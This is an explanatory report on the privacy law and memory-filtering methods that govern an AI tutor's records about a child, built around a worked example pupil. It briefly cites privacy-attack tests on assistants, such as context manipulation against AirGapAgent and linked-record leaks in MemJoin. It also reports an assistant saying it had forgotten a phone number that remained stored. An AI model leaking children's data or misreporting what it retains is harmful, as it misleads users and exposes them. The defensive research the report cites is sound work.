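Article 8 applies only where consent is the lawful basis for using a younger child's data, although *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) describes it as if it applied to all such use. A school that relies on its public task doesn't need consent under this article. A company might try to rely on a contract instead, but it would then have to show that a contract with a 12-year-old is valid, which Article 8 leaves to national law.

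### Maya's diagnosis

Health data is one of the GDPR's special categories, so the tutor needs an exception as well as a lawful basis before it can store Maya's ADHD diagnosis. For a consumer app, the most likely exception is explicit consent for a stated purpose, which a parent would have to give because of Maya's age. Mentioning the diagnosis in a chat is not explicit consent to store it. A school might instead rely on national law about pupils with special needs.

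The setting for shorter exercises is probably easier to keep. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that information counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals something sensitive, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. A preference for shorter exercises reveals little on its own, since many pupils want them, but it reveals much more if the record adds that the reason is attention problems.

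Since July 2026, an exception in EU law has allowed AI companies to use special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The companies can't share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This exception could apply to a developer checking whether an AI tutor works worse for pupils with ADHD.

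### When the tutor draws its own conclusion

Loomba and Leong point out that a wrong inference, such as "low motivation" after a missed week of practice, is an accuracy problem under the GDPR. People have a right to have it corrected.

*Nowak* limits this right in a way that works well for a tutor. The court reasoned that a wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, because the record is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. Maya therefore couldn't make the tutor change her recorded answer from −2x − 6 to −2x + 6. She would have a good case for challenging "low motivation", and also "struggles with fractions" if it was still there after she had learned them. "4 of 10 right on adding fractions, 12 March" would remain accurate even after she improved.

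Her main rights apply differently to what she typed and what the software concluded:

| Right | Her messages and answers | The tutor's inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | Yes |
| Correction | If the tutor recorded them wrongly | If they are wrong or out of date |
| Erasure | On the grounds the law lists | On the same grounds |
| Portability | If the lawful basis is consent or contract | Generally no |

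The organisation normally has a month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests. It must erase data it no longer needs, and if it held data only by consent, it must erase that data once someone withdraws consent. People can also request erasure of data that an online service collected from them by consent when they were children, and Maya could still do this as an adult. Erasure requests are hard to carry out because copies of the data can survive in summaries and embeddings.

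Portability means receiving the data in a form that another service can read. EU regulators say it covers what a person provided, including records of their activity, but not what the company inferred. Maya could take her answers to a new tutor but might not be able to take her mastery estimates.

### When an education system is high-risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties that depend on what an AI system is for. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes four in education:

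- deciding who is admitted to a school or course
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- detecting cheating in tests.

The second covers a school tutor that marks Maya's algebra and uses the results to choose her next exercise. It's less clear whether it also covers an app she uses at home, because the wording refers to learning in educational institutions. A chatbot that only explains homework when asked is probably not high-risk.

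The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. It does not exempt systems that profile people, which means using automated processing to evaluate things such as their performance, preferences or behaviour. A learner model does this, so a company that adds one to a school tutor will find it hard to claim the exemption.

High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and logs. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists education among the uses affected. The amendment did not change the GDPR's general rules, which already apply.

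If a company launches a tutor before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once it makes a significant change to the design. Adding persistent memory might well be such a change. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. These rules give companies a reason to launch before the 2027 date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

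Since February 2025, the EU has prohibited AI systems from inferring people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from typed text. An AI tutor that recorded Maya as "anxious" based on her voice could break the rule, but it would not if it relied on her typed messages.

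### Six months or ten years?

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19 automatically generated logs* requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, such as schools that use the systems.

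The Act's ten-year retention period covers technical documentation, quality-management records, decisions by the bodies that assess systems, and the declaration that the system complies, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. The list does not include logs, so a company could not cite this article to justify keeping Maya's conversations for ten years.

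Six months is still a long time for a child who wants a remark deleted. If the logs contained full conversations, six months at three sessions a week would cover about 78 of Maya's sessions, or 468,000 tokens. Even if she deleted her remark about the divorce the next day, it could remain in the logs until spring.

The two laws also make exceptions for each other. The six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that another law obliges a company to keep. No court has had to decide which exception prevails for a tutor, since the logging duties haven't started. A company can avoid most of the problem because Article 12 doesn't require an education system to log the conversation. It could record that the software created entry 412 on 6 October and deleted it on 7 October, without recording what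 the entry said.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and set 13 as the age at which children can consent to online services using their personal data. Its Children's Code, which came fully into effect in September 2021, covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Addae and colleagues explain that it is a statutory code of practice rather than a separate law.

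Two of its fifteen standards apply directly to memory. A service should collect and keep only the minimum data needed for the parts a child is knowingly using, and give the child a separate choice about each part. It should also turn profiling off by default unless it has a compelling reason not to. An adaptive tutor has a good reason to estimate Maya's skills, because it can't choose exercises without doing so. A good reason to profile her moods would be harder to find.

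Whether the code applies to education technology depends on who controls the data. It covers an app that Maya's family obtains directly, but not schools or a company that uses pupils' data only on a school's instructions and for the school's educational purposes. The code does apply if the company also uses the data for its own purposes, such as developing products. A school's tutor that falls outside the code must still comply with the UK GDPR.

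In a January 2026 report on AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned that organisations might define their purposes for processing data too broadly and process more than they need. A tutor that plans lessons and writes its own notes has some of the same features as an agent, and "personalising Maya's experience" would be too broad a purpose.

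On 8 October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that ten large AI developers had changed their data practices or promised to. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO also warned that an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance. According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), it asked for evidence by 20 November on subjects including logging and who counts as the controller. The ICO will use the evidence to inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on these subjects as forthcoming.

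According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the regulator accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is an unsolved problem. This matters less for memory entries because they are stored outside the model. The law firm Freeths, in *The autonomous governance frontier*, argues that even these are hard to remove from a searchable database without making the agent less useful. This difficulty applies more to the records derived from an entry than to the entry itself.

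### India and Canada

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. It requires a parent's verifiable consent to process a child's data, and bans tracking or behavioural monitoring of children and advertising targeted at them. The Act doesn't define tracking or behavioural monitoring, but a learner model that records a child's answers for months could easily count as both.

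Rules that the government issued in November 2025 exempt educational institutions from the consent requirement and the tracking ban when they track children for educational activities or safety. Under the timetable issued with the rules, the children's provisions apply from May 2027. The exemption would let Maya's school use a learner model without breaking the ban. It is unclear whether a company that sells a tutoring app to families counts as an educational institution, so the same software might be lawful at school and unlawful at home.

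The Indian rules also limit deletion by requiring organisations to keep personal data and logs for at least a year after processing, so that the state can obtain them for purposes such as national security. This minimum is twice the EU's for logs, and it covers personal data as well.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses is less specific. Addae and colleagues note that it sets no age of consent and gives no explicit right to erasure. A company has to judge whether a child can understand what it will do with the data, and ask a parent for consent if the child can't.

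### What regulators have punished

The clearest finding on retention comes from South Korea, where the privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (a little over $90,000) in April 2021. The company had used messages from its relationship-advice apps to develop a chatbot called Iruda. It had collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without parental consent. It had also failed to destroy the data of users who had closed their accounts, and to destroy or separately store the data of users who had been inactive for a year.

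European cases have mostly concerned other duties. Italy's regulator fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025 for processing personal data without a lawful basis, giving inadequate privacy information and having no effective age checks. In Britain, the ICO investigated whether Snap had properly assessed the risks its My AI chatbot posed to users aged 13 to 17. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap revised its assessment.

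In 2022 the ICO reprimanded England's Department for Education after a screening company used a database of up to 28 million learners' records to check the ages of people opening gambling accounts. The reprimand was for poor transparency and security. The ICO did not order the department to shorten its 66-year retention period for the records.

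## Which methods store only the information that is needed?

Under the GDPR and COPPA, a company may keep only the data it needs, but it has to work out for itself how software can separate a useful remark from a private one. One message often contains both. Suppose Maya types this on 6 October: "I've got ADHD, so can I have shorter exercises? And I didn't practise because my parents are getting divorced." The software can hold back information before the message leaves her device, when it writes a memory entry, while it stores the entry, and when it retrieves the entry.

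### Before the message is sent

Attribution Shield, which Dash and colleagues built after studying ChatGPT's memories, checks a message before the user sends it. A language model reads the draft and the earlier conversation, then predicts what memory entry an assistant would write. If the entry would be sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests a wording that reveals less. In one example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" Maya's message might become "Can I have shorter exercises? I didn't practise this week."

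To build the tool, the researchers had GPT-4o reword donated messages that contained personal data. They gave open models a few of these examples, from only five people, and tested the models on about 13,600 messages. Two of the researchers rated a sample of the predicted memory entries and found that 78% to 84% closely matched the entries ChatGPT had written.

The test of the rewordings was much smaller, with about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated 94% to 100% of the rewordings as less revealing than the originals, depending on the training method, but human annotators judged that 87% to 91% still led to a useful answer. Each message changes the result by nearly three percentage points.

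That test compared single answers, but a tutor has to gather information about a student over many sessions. If Maya types "I keep losing the minus sign" and the tool changes it to "Why do people lose minus signs?", she gets a good explanation, but the tutor gets no information about her. A tutor should therefore reword only remarks that have nothing to do with learning. The models also have 20 to 32 billion parameters, probably too many for a child's tablet, so another server would have to process the original draft. A 12-year-old may also ignore the suggestion.

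### When the software writes an entry

A filter at the next point lets the tutor use a remark during the session without storing it. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American adults about times they had wanted an assistant to forget something. The 179 incidents fell into 15 categories, including familiar ones such as health, finances and family, and others, such as negative self-image and emotional vulnerability, that Anthropic's public list of sensitive topics for Claude does not name.

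The researchers built these categories into a filter called FENCE, which withholds sensitive information unless there is a clear reason to keep it:

1. The user chooses which categories to protect. All 15 are on at the start.
2. A small language model, running locally, checks each message against the categories.
3. If a message matches, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours. The user can extend that period or lift the protection.

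FENCE would catch Maya's diagnosis and the divorce. It would probably also catch "I'm hopeless at fractions", which could prevent a lasting label. But because it acts on whole conversations, it would discard everything else from 6 October, including two examples of her sign error. If she said something private in one in four sessions, the tutor would lose 30 of her 120 sessions. A tutor would therefore need to filter individual facts. Some participants also objected to losing whole conversations, and one suggested removing only the sensitive details.

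It would also need a good classifier. Xu and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic. Three researchers had marked which of the 15 categories applied to each message.

| Model | Sensitive matches found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (can run locally) | 79.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (can run locally) | 81.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 64.4% |
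| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 66.4% |

FENCE's local model missed 18% of the matches, and about a third of its flags were wrong. That share could be higher in algebra sessions, where sensitive remarks are rarer than in the test.

In a separate study, 15 adults tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page with the same invented scenario. Their median rating for understanding what the system remembered was 3.5 with the ordinary page and 4.5 with FENCE, and their median rating for trust was 3 and 4. Mental effort was not significantly lower with FENCE. Participants did not report that FENCE was less useful, but a one-hour session is too short to test this, since people notice a missing memory only weeks later.

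Changing what the assistant says may also reduce what it has to store. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes a simulation that compared two approaches. In one, the software anonymised its summaries before saving them. In the other, the assistant avoided mentioning or assuming personal attributes unless the user raised them. Both made it harder to infer those attributes from the stored record, and the second kept the conversations more coherent. By the same logic, a tutor that doesn't ask about a learner's home life will have fewer remarks to filter.

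### Storing exact values separately

Sometimes an assistant needs a private detail for one task but not for others. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, propose a system called SP-Mem for such cases:

1. When the software writes an entry, it looks for 37 types of private information and replaces each value with a vaguer one. "Primary insomnia" becomes "sleep issue", an age of 34 becomes "adult", and a bank account number keeps only its last four digits.
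2. It puts the vague version in searchable memory and the exact value in a protected store. A key links the two.
3. When the user makes a request, a language model determines whether the task needs an exact private value. If so, the assistant asks for permission.
4. With permission, the software restores only the values the task needs. Otherwise the assistant works from the vague version.

The researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 invented adults, with tasks in finance, medicine, education and mental support. They tested SP-Mem on a sample of 100 of them, with 2,100 past dialogues and 5,400 queries. SP-Mem found 99.2% of the private values, and 96.5% of its detections were correct. It did much better than FENCE's classifier, but its task was easier because many values had fixed formats, such as phone numbers, and the detector and the test were based on the same list of 37 types.

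When a task needed only the user's preferences, a model that read the full history exposed an exact private value in 16% of its answers. SP-Mem reduced this to 0.33%. When a task needed private values but the user refused permission, about 1.2% of SP-Mem's answers still contained one. SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have. Those failures make the assistant less useful but don't reduce privacy, because it then works from the vague version.

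The loss of usefulness is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues report how often SP-Mem's answers won or tied against another system's, counting a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The full history still had the advantage on some education tasks. When users gave permission and the task needed both preferences and private values, SP-Mem won or tied against the full history on task completion in 50% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 and 40.8% with Qwen3-14B. It did better on personalisation, at about 70% with both models. SP-Mem used about 30% as many tokens as the full history, but slightly more than the other memory systems tested.

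SP-Mem has problems with Maya's message. Its list of private types covers a user's own marital status but has no entry for a parent's divorce. It might change "ADHD" to "attention issue", which is still health information about a child, though the benchmark would not count this as exposure. The exact diagnosis also stays on the company's disk, so the system limits access more than storage. In New York, the tutor could not use the diagnosis in a later session even with Maya's permission.

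### Replacing and expiring entries

An entry that was worth storing in October may be useless by January. Fortunate Recall, by Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, sorts facts into 11 categories according to how they change over time. A language model extracts each fact and labels it with a category, a key such as "Maya: preferred format", any relevant date, and a state such as active or replaced. Fixed rules then rank the entries for each question:

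score = βσ + log ρ − λd + log V + log Ω + log M

Here σ is the entry's similarity to the question, with weight β, and ρ measures how well its category suits the question. The entry is d days old and loses weight at rate λ. V falls to 0 once an event's date has passed, Ω falls towards 0 when a newer entry with the same key replaces this one, and M is 0 if the entry's state makes it unsuitable, for example because the user has retracted it. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single 0 excludes the entry.

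A preference loses half its weight in 6 days, a fact about health in 12, and a fact about a relationship in 19. At these base rates, after a three-week holiday Maya's preference for diagrams would have 2^(−21/6) = 9% of its original weight, while her parents' divorce would still have 2^(−21/19) = 46%. How often the software uses an entry also affects its weight. This order of forgetting is wrong for a tutor. The rates reflect how quickly facts tend to change, so a designer would have to set new ones based on how long each fact is useful for teaching.

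Mullick and Tüzün tested the system on 516 questions about 40 invented people over 18 simulated months. The facts it retrieved passed the test for 76.9% of questions, compared with 61% for Mem0. When GPT-5.4 answered from those facts, 13.0% of all its answers contained invented or outdated claims, compared with 32.2% when it used Mem0. It answered correctly in 31.2% of cases, compared with 18.6% with Mem0, and declined to answer in 42.1%, compared with 28.7%.

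Most of the gain in correct answers came from simple rules for replacing, expiring and retracting facts. When the researchers removed the categories and kept these rules, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but invented or outdated claims doubled. In another test, having more than about seven categories brought little further benefit.

Replacement can also delete useful facts if the keys are too broad. On an independent benchmark, the system got 131 of 280 questions right with its rules and 135 without them, mainly because new entries had replaced facts that were still correct. If a tutor filed both Maya's sign error and a problem with fractions under "Maya: current difficulty", the second would erase the first.

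Retraction was the weakest part. The software detected only 19 of 40 scripted requests to drop a fact and cleanly suppressed the fact in two cases. Fortunate Recall also hides old facts instead of deleting them, so a company would need a separate deletion step to meet its legal duties. Expiry alone may not improve privacy much. Lin and colleagues cite a simulation in which several retention policies differed in cost and usefulness but not significantly in privacy scores.

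### Limiting what each task can read

An entry's category isn't always enough to decide how to handle it, because the same fact can be appropriate in one setting and intrusive in another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the term "contextual integrity" for the idea that information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. According to Lin and colleagues, studies of such decisions consider the type of data, the recipient, the purpose and the terms on which the information is shared.

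Maya mentioned the divorce to explain one missed week. If the tutor replies kindly and suggests an easier plan for that week, it uses the remark as she intended. If it asks in March how things are at home, or includes the divorce in a progress report to her teacher, it uses the remark in a setting she didn't choose. The request for shorter exercises is appropriate to share with the software that selects exercises, but not to show on a class leaderboard.

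A company can apply this idea by giving each task its own view of memory. In AirGapAgent, one model has access to the full profile and selects the data a task needs. A second model, which talks to outsiders, receives only that selection. The system protected private data 97% of the time in a single-turn test with invented profiles, where attackers changed the apparent context to obtain more data. In Maya's tutor, the exercise selector could read her errors, her mastery estimates and the length setting, while the program that writes reports for teachers could read only the skills.

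Stricter limits can also make answers worse. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which admitting fewer entries to the context window reduced leaks between subject areas in one configuration but made the answers less useful.

### When an exercise looks like a driving licence

Mathematics makes filtering harder because filters can mistake ordinary numbers for identifiers, as Presidio did in the tutoring sessions that Zhou and colleagues examined. In one message, it apparently removed everything after "1335" in the answer to 9351 ÷ 7, labelling the rest as a driving licence number. It used that label 941 times, and more than 99% of those uses were wrong. It also removed the names of people in word problems, such as the owner of five apples.

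The researchers corrected the errors with the help of a language model and invented replacements for the real personal details. The result is a benchmark called MathEd-PII, which they used to compare Presidio with several language models. The F1 score combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with recall R (the share of personal details found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
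|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 25.4% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic instructions | 88.7% | 76.0% | 0.818 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, warned about mathematics | 86.9% | 73.5% | 0.796 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which passages were mathematical | 88.8% | 76.4% | 0.821 |

Presidio wrongly labeled 3,386 pieces of text as dates, an easy mistake with fractions such as 4/12. Gemini made this mistake 16 times when told which passages were mathematical. Nearly all of Gemini's improvement came from using a language model instead of Presidio, although Zhou and colleagues credit much of the improvement to instructions about mathematics. The instructions helped GPT-5.2 a little more than Gemini, raising its F1 from 0.732 to 0.758.

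Filtering would therefore leave the exercises mostly intact, but the best method still missed nearly a quarter of the personal details, and 38% of those in mathematical passages. The sessions contained about two personal details each. At that rate, Maya's 120 sessions would contain about 240, and roughly 57 would remain after filtering.

Even a perfect filter of this type would leave the most sensitive part of Maya's message. It detects names, schools, ages and similar identifiers, so it could turn "Maya has ADHD" into "[name] has ADHD". That may help when a company shares transcripts with researchers, but it does little to protect a memory entry stored under Maya's account. A tutor can avoid much of the trouble with numbers by saving each exercise and answer in separate fields and applying the privacy filter only to the rest of the conversation.

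### Maya's five items in a combined pipeline

On 6 October, the tool on Maya's device suggests leaving out the reasons for her request. She ignores the suggestion and sends the original message. The tutor replies kindly, shortens the exercises and continues the lesson. Afterwards, the software splits the session into facts, filters out those about health and family, and saves the rest with a purpose and an expiry rule. It keeps the conversation for a week in case of technical problems, then deletes it.

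The table shows one possible set of rules. The periods are examples that a company could try to justify, not legal limits.

| Item | What the tutor stores | How long | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error | "−2(x − 3) became −2x − 6", with a count and the latest date | Until three correct answers in a row and another a month later | Choosing and explaining algebra exercises |
| One-step equations | A mastery estimate and the date of the last exercise | Until the course ends, plus the summer | Skipping or reviewing the skill |
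| Prefers diagrams | "Format: diagrams first" | Until she changes it; the tutor asks again each term | Explanations |
| ADHD diagnosis | No diagnosis, only "Exercise length: short" | Until she changes it; the tutor asks again each term | Setting exercise length |
| Parents' divorce | Nothing | The remark disappears with the conversation after a week | The session in which she mentioned it |

The tutor also records the question, her answer and the date for each exercise. At about 15 tokens each, the records of her 1,500 exercises would take up 22,500 tokens, or 3% of the full history. If the software missed the sign error in October, it could still find the error in these records in January. It could not recover a helpful explanation from a deleted conversation, so this design is somewhat less accurate than plain retrieval, which keeps everything.

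SP-Mem's protected store has no role here, because none of the tutor's tasks requires the exact diagnosis. It would be more useful for something like a school login, which the tutor might need for one task but should never include in a lesson.

The filter will sometimes fail. Suppose Maya mentions the divorce in five sessions, and the filter has the same, independent chance of missing each mention. With the local model's recall of 81.7%, the chance that at least one mention gets into memory is 1 − 0.817⁵ = 64%. With the best model tested, it is 25%. In practice, mistakes probably aren't independent, since a model that misses one wording may miss it every time. Either way, the company needs to recheck what it has stored as well as filter new entries.

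### Remarks that depend on context

Classifiers do worst on cases where people disagree. In the FENCE tests, Gemini's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching cases) was 97% when all three researchers agreed about a label and 66% when they were split. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers disagreed, for example, about whether a serious injury at work counted as a traumatic event.

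A correct label can also lead to the wrong result. One participant pointed out that a character's trauma in a story is sensitive material, but a writer would want the assistant to remember it. Similarly, a tutor might discard a word problem about a family sharing a debt. The opposite mistake, saving sensitive information, is more serious. A filter that checks each message separately may save "I'm at Dad's new flat this week" as an ordinary change of schedule because it contains none of the usual words for divorce.

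### Harmless facts that reveal private ones

Removing the diagnosis doesn't prevent someone from guessing it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of students have ADHD, and that 60% of them ask for short exercises, compared with 15% of other students. Among students with the short-exercise setting, the share with ADHD would be

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 31%.

Now suppose that 50% of students with ADHD get extra time in tests, compared with 5% of other students, and that the two arrangements are otherwise unrelated. A student with both would have an 82% probability of having ADHD, even though neither entry mentions a medical condition.

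Such combinations are hard to block without making an assistant less useful. MemJoin, a benchmark from Lin and colleagues, tests whether an assistant reveals a sensitive link between separate records. In 287 cases with the memory system A-Mem, the assistant revealed the link 13.9% of the time and completed its task 20.2% of the time. Hiding the sensitive values in the retrieved text stopped the leaks but cut task completion to 5.2%. Removing the details that connected the records was a better compromise. It reduced leaks to 5.6% of cases and task completion only to 19.2%, although the assistant refused requests about twice as often.

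For Maya's tutor, this is another reason to give each task a separate view. The exercise selector needs the length setting and a test simulator needs the extra time allowance, but no program has to read both. Someone with access to the whole database could still combine them. Anyone who sees that her exercises are always short could make the first guess without reading the tutor's memory.

### A diagnosis that is both private and useful

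The setting for short exercises is a good substitute for the diagnosis only if exercise length is all that needs to change. A specialist teacher might also use the diagnosis to plan breaks or reduce distractions on the screen. A designer can list the tutoring decisions that the diagnosis would affect and offer a setting for each one. Maya could then choose short exercises and a plain screen without giving a reason.

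Storing settings instead of a diagnosis also avoids assumptions that may not fit her. A language model that reads "has ADHD" at the start of every session might simplify explanations she would have understood, and it would probably be less likely to do so if it read "Exercise length: short" instead. None of the studies cited here compared settings with a stored diagnosis, so the effect of this choice on learning is unknown.

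Settings can't cover a need that nobody anticipated, so Maya might have to mention her diagnosis again when one arises. A setting based on her diagnosis also carries the legal risk in New York described earlier, which the company could reduce by offering the setting to every student.

### Which protections have proof behind them?

Lin and colleagues compared 22 representative methods. They class only four as having direct evidence from protecting one person's stored memory over time, all of it from controlled tests. Fourteen others come from different settings, such as training a model on many people's data.

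Many of the 22 methods offer mathematical guarantees, but most of these guarantees concern how developers train a model or refine its instructions. Two apply to a person's stored memory. Opal uses protected hardware and disguises its reading patterns so the server's operator can't tell which entries the software reads. DP-MemView limits how much the text it retrieves can reveal about a protected attribute.

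| Protection | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping private values out of searchable memory | Tests with invented users | Real use over months, and inference from what remains |
| Hiding which entries the software reads | Proof for Opal, if its hardware is secure | What the tutor's answers reveal |
| Limiting what retrieved text reveals | Proof for DP-MemView, if the memory has a fixed layout | Memory that software keeps rewriting |
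| Not using a fact after someone withdraws it | Tests of later answers | Whether copies survive |
| Erasing everything derived from a fact | None over long use | Summaries, backups and models trained on the data |

The last gap matters because, in two benchmarks that Lin and colleagues cite, software could reconstruct a secret from summaries and fragments after researchers had deleted the original record.

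The proofs also guarantee less protection when one fact affects several records. DP-MemView relies on differential privacy, which limits how much an output can depend on a protected piece of data. If the limit is ε, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of the data as with another. For a single record and ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.6, so an observer learns little. When a fact affects k records, the general limit becomes kε. If Maya's remark about the divorce affected six records, the factor would be e³, or about 20. A designer can set a tighter limit for all six together, but only if the software has tracked which records the remark affected.

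## Who can consent for a learner, and who should hold the record?

Someone has to choose the settings for every filter and expiry rule in an AI tutor's memory. For a 12-year-old, the law usually gives that choice to a parent or a school, neither of which takes part in the sessions.

Consent to memory means little unless the person giving it knows what the tutor will store and infer, can refuse without losing the lessons, and can withdraw later. The first condition is hard to meet because most inferences don't exist yet when the company asks for consent. Maya's mother might agree to "personalised learning" in September without knowing that the software will record "low motivation" in October. Dash and colleagues, and Zaman and Hoque, found that even adults using ChatGPT rarely choose what goes into its memory.

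Refusing consent is difficult too. If Maya's whole class does algebra with the tutor, her parents can hardly keep her from using it. A company could make refusal realistic by offering a version that stores only mastery estimates. If parents consent and later withdraw, a remark can remain in summaries and lesson plans even after someone deletes the original.

### Do people notice and use the controls?

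In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of users thought an assistant's memory ended with the conversation, and some opened a new chat to "reset" it. A person who believes this hasn't meaningfully agreed to persistent memory, even if they ticked a consent box.

Many chatbot users worry about privacy, but fewer act on it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 82% of surveyed US ChatGPT users regarded chat data as sensitive or highly sensitive. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 UK adults who used chatbots at least monthly. About half knew they could delete their chat history, and 31% had done so. Only 29% knew they could opt out of having their chats used to train models, and 7% had opted out. Many also misunderstood the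 controls. For example, 43% thought that deleting a chat would remove what the model had learned from it within days.

That survey covered chat data, not memory. To study how people use memory controls, Xu and colleagues gave 15 adults an ordinary assistant with a memory page and asked them to deal with something they didn't want it to remember. Three found the page. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked it to forget a phone number and then tested whether it had. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe it. All 15 had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were probably more motivated than most users, and a 12-year-old is unlikely to do better.

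### Asking once, every time or each term

Maya's session on 6 October produced five facts worth storing. If every session did the same and the tutor asked about each fact, she would face 600 decisions a year and would probably soon approve everything without reading it. Being asked "May I remember that your parents are divorcing?" can also be unwelcome, because she may have wanted to drop the subject.

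In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people who use AI companions similarly distinguished between a system using a memory and announcing that it has one. The study suggests that closing, redirecting or restarting a conversation is evidence of how far someone expects memory to reach. If Maya mentions the divorce and goes straight back to algebra, tutoring software could take that to mean she doesn't want it remembered, without having to ask her.

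Asking for consent once at the start takes almost no effort, but the answer has to cover things nobody has foreseen. Standing rules, such as the 15 protected categories in FENCE, are more specific and apply to every later session. Xu and colleagues' participants liked not having to clean up afterwards, but people can misread the rules they choose.

Tonni (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, tested this with an invented purchase, a desk bought to fit a temporary workspace. Twenty adults chose whether an assistant could use the purchase in later recommendations for any task, only for the original task, or not at all. They saw one example that their rule allowed and one that it blocked, then predicted whether the rule would let the assistant use the purchase to recommend a lamp for the same workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten people got at least one prediction wrong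 or weren't sure. None of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers and took a median of 41 seconds, so the exact numbers mean little.

The examples were part of the problem. For a rule limiting the purchase to the original task, an editor could show 39 different pairs of allowed and blocked uses. In 36 of them, every possible rule would have blocked the second use, so people could learn nothing from it about their own choice. Likewise, Maya's mother would learn nothing about her choice from a preview in which the tutor refuses to tell classmates about the ADHD, if no setting would allow that. She would learn more by seeing whether the short-exercise setting still applies when Maya starts geometry. Three or four well-chosen examples were enough to distinguish all the rules in this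 simple editor, but nobody has tested whether such examples help people choose.

Standing rules can also just postpone the decision. Tonni cites an experiment by Ting Yan on AI agents in which rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than reviewing each action did. In most of those rules, users told the agent to ask.

A review each term would suit a tutor better than either extreme. A 2,000-token profile is about 1,500 words. An adult can read that in seven minutes, and a parent and child could go through it together. Unlike consent given in September, a review can catch a wrong inference. None of the studies cited here tested termly reviews, and the survey results suggest that many families would skip them. If nobody responds, the tutor should therefore let personal entries expire instead of renewing them.

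### When parents, schools and learners disagree

Maya's mother may want the tutor to remember the diagnosis so that nobody has to explain it again. Maya's teacher may want to know why she missed a week of practice. Maya may want the tutor to remember the diagrams, but she may not want anyone at school to find out about the rest.

The remark about the divorce is the hardest case. If Maya's parents disputed custody, either might use COPPA's right of review to read what she had said about the other. An older student might want to ask the tutor about her sexuality or a parent's drinking, but may not ask if she expects her parents to read the conversation. But a parent who can see nothing may miss a sign of danger.

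It helps to separate the power to decide what is kept from the power to read it. A parent could choose the categories and retention periods without seeing the conversations. Maya, her parents and her teacher could all see the mastery estimates, but only Maya could reread her sessions, with a narrow exception for safety. For a child under 13, a company can't withhold stored text from a parent, but it can delete the text after a week. Maya could make more of the choices as she gets older, in keeping with Canada's maturity-based approach to consent.

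### What companies let parents control

ChatGPT divides control between parents and teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. The parent can then turn off "Reference saved memories", which is on by default except in some regions. The teenager can see this setting but can't change it. The parent can't read the teenager's chats. OpenAI may alert the parent if trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI deactivates the account over conversations about violence. The alert doesn't include a transcript. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. The controls end when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older.

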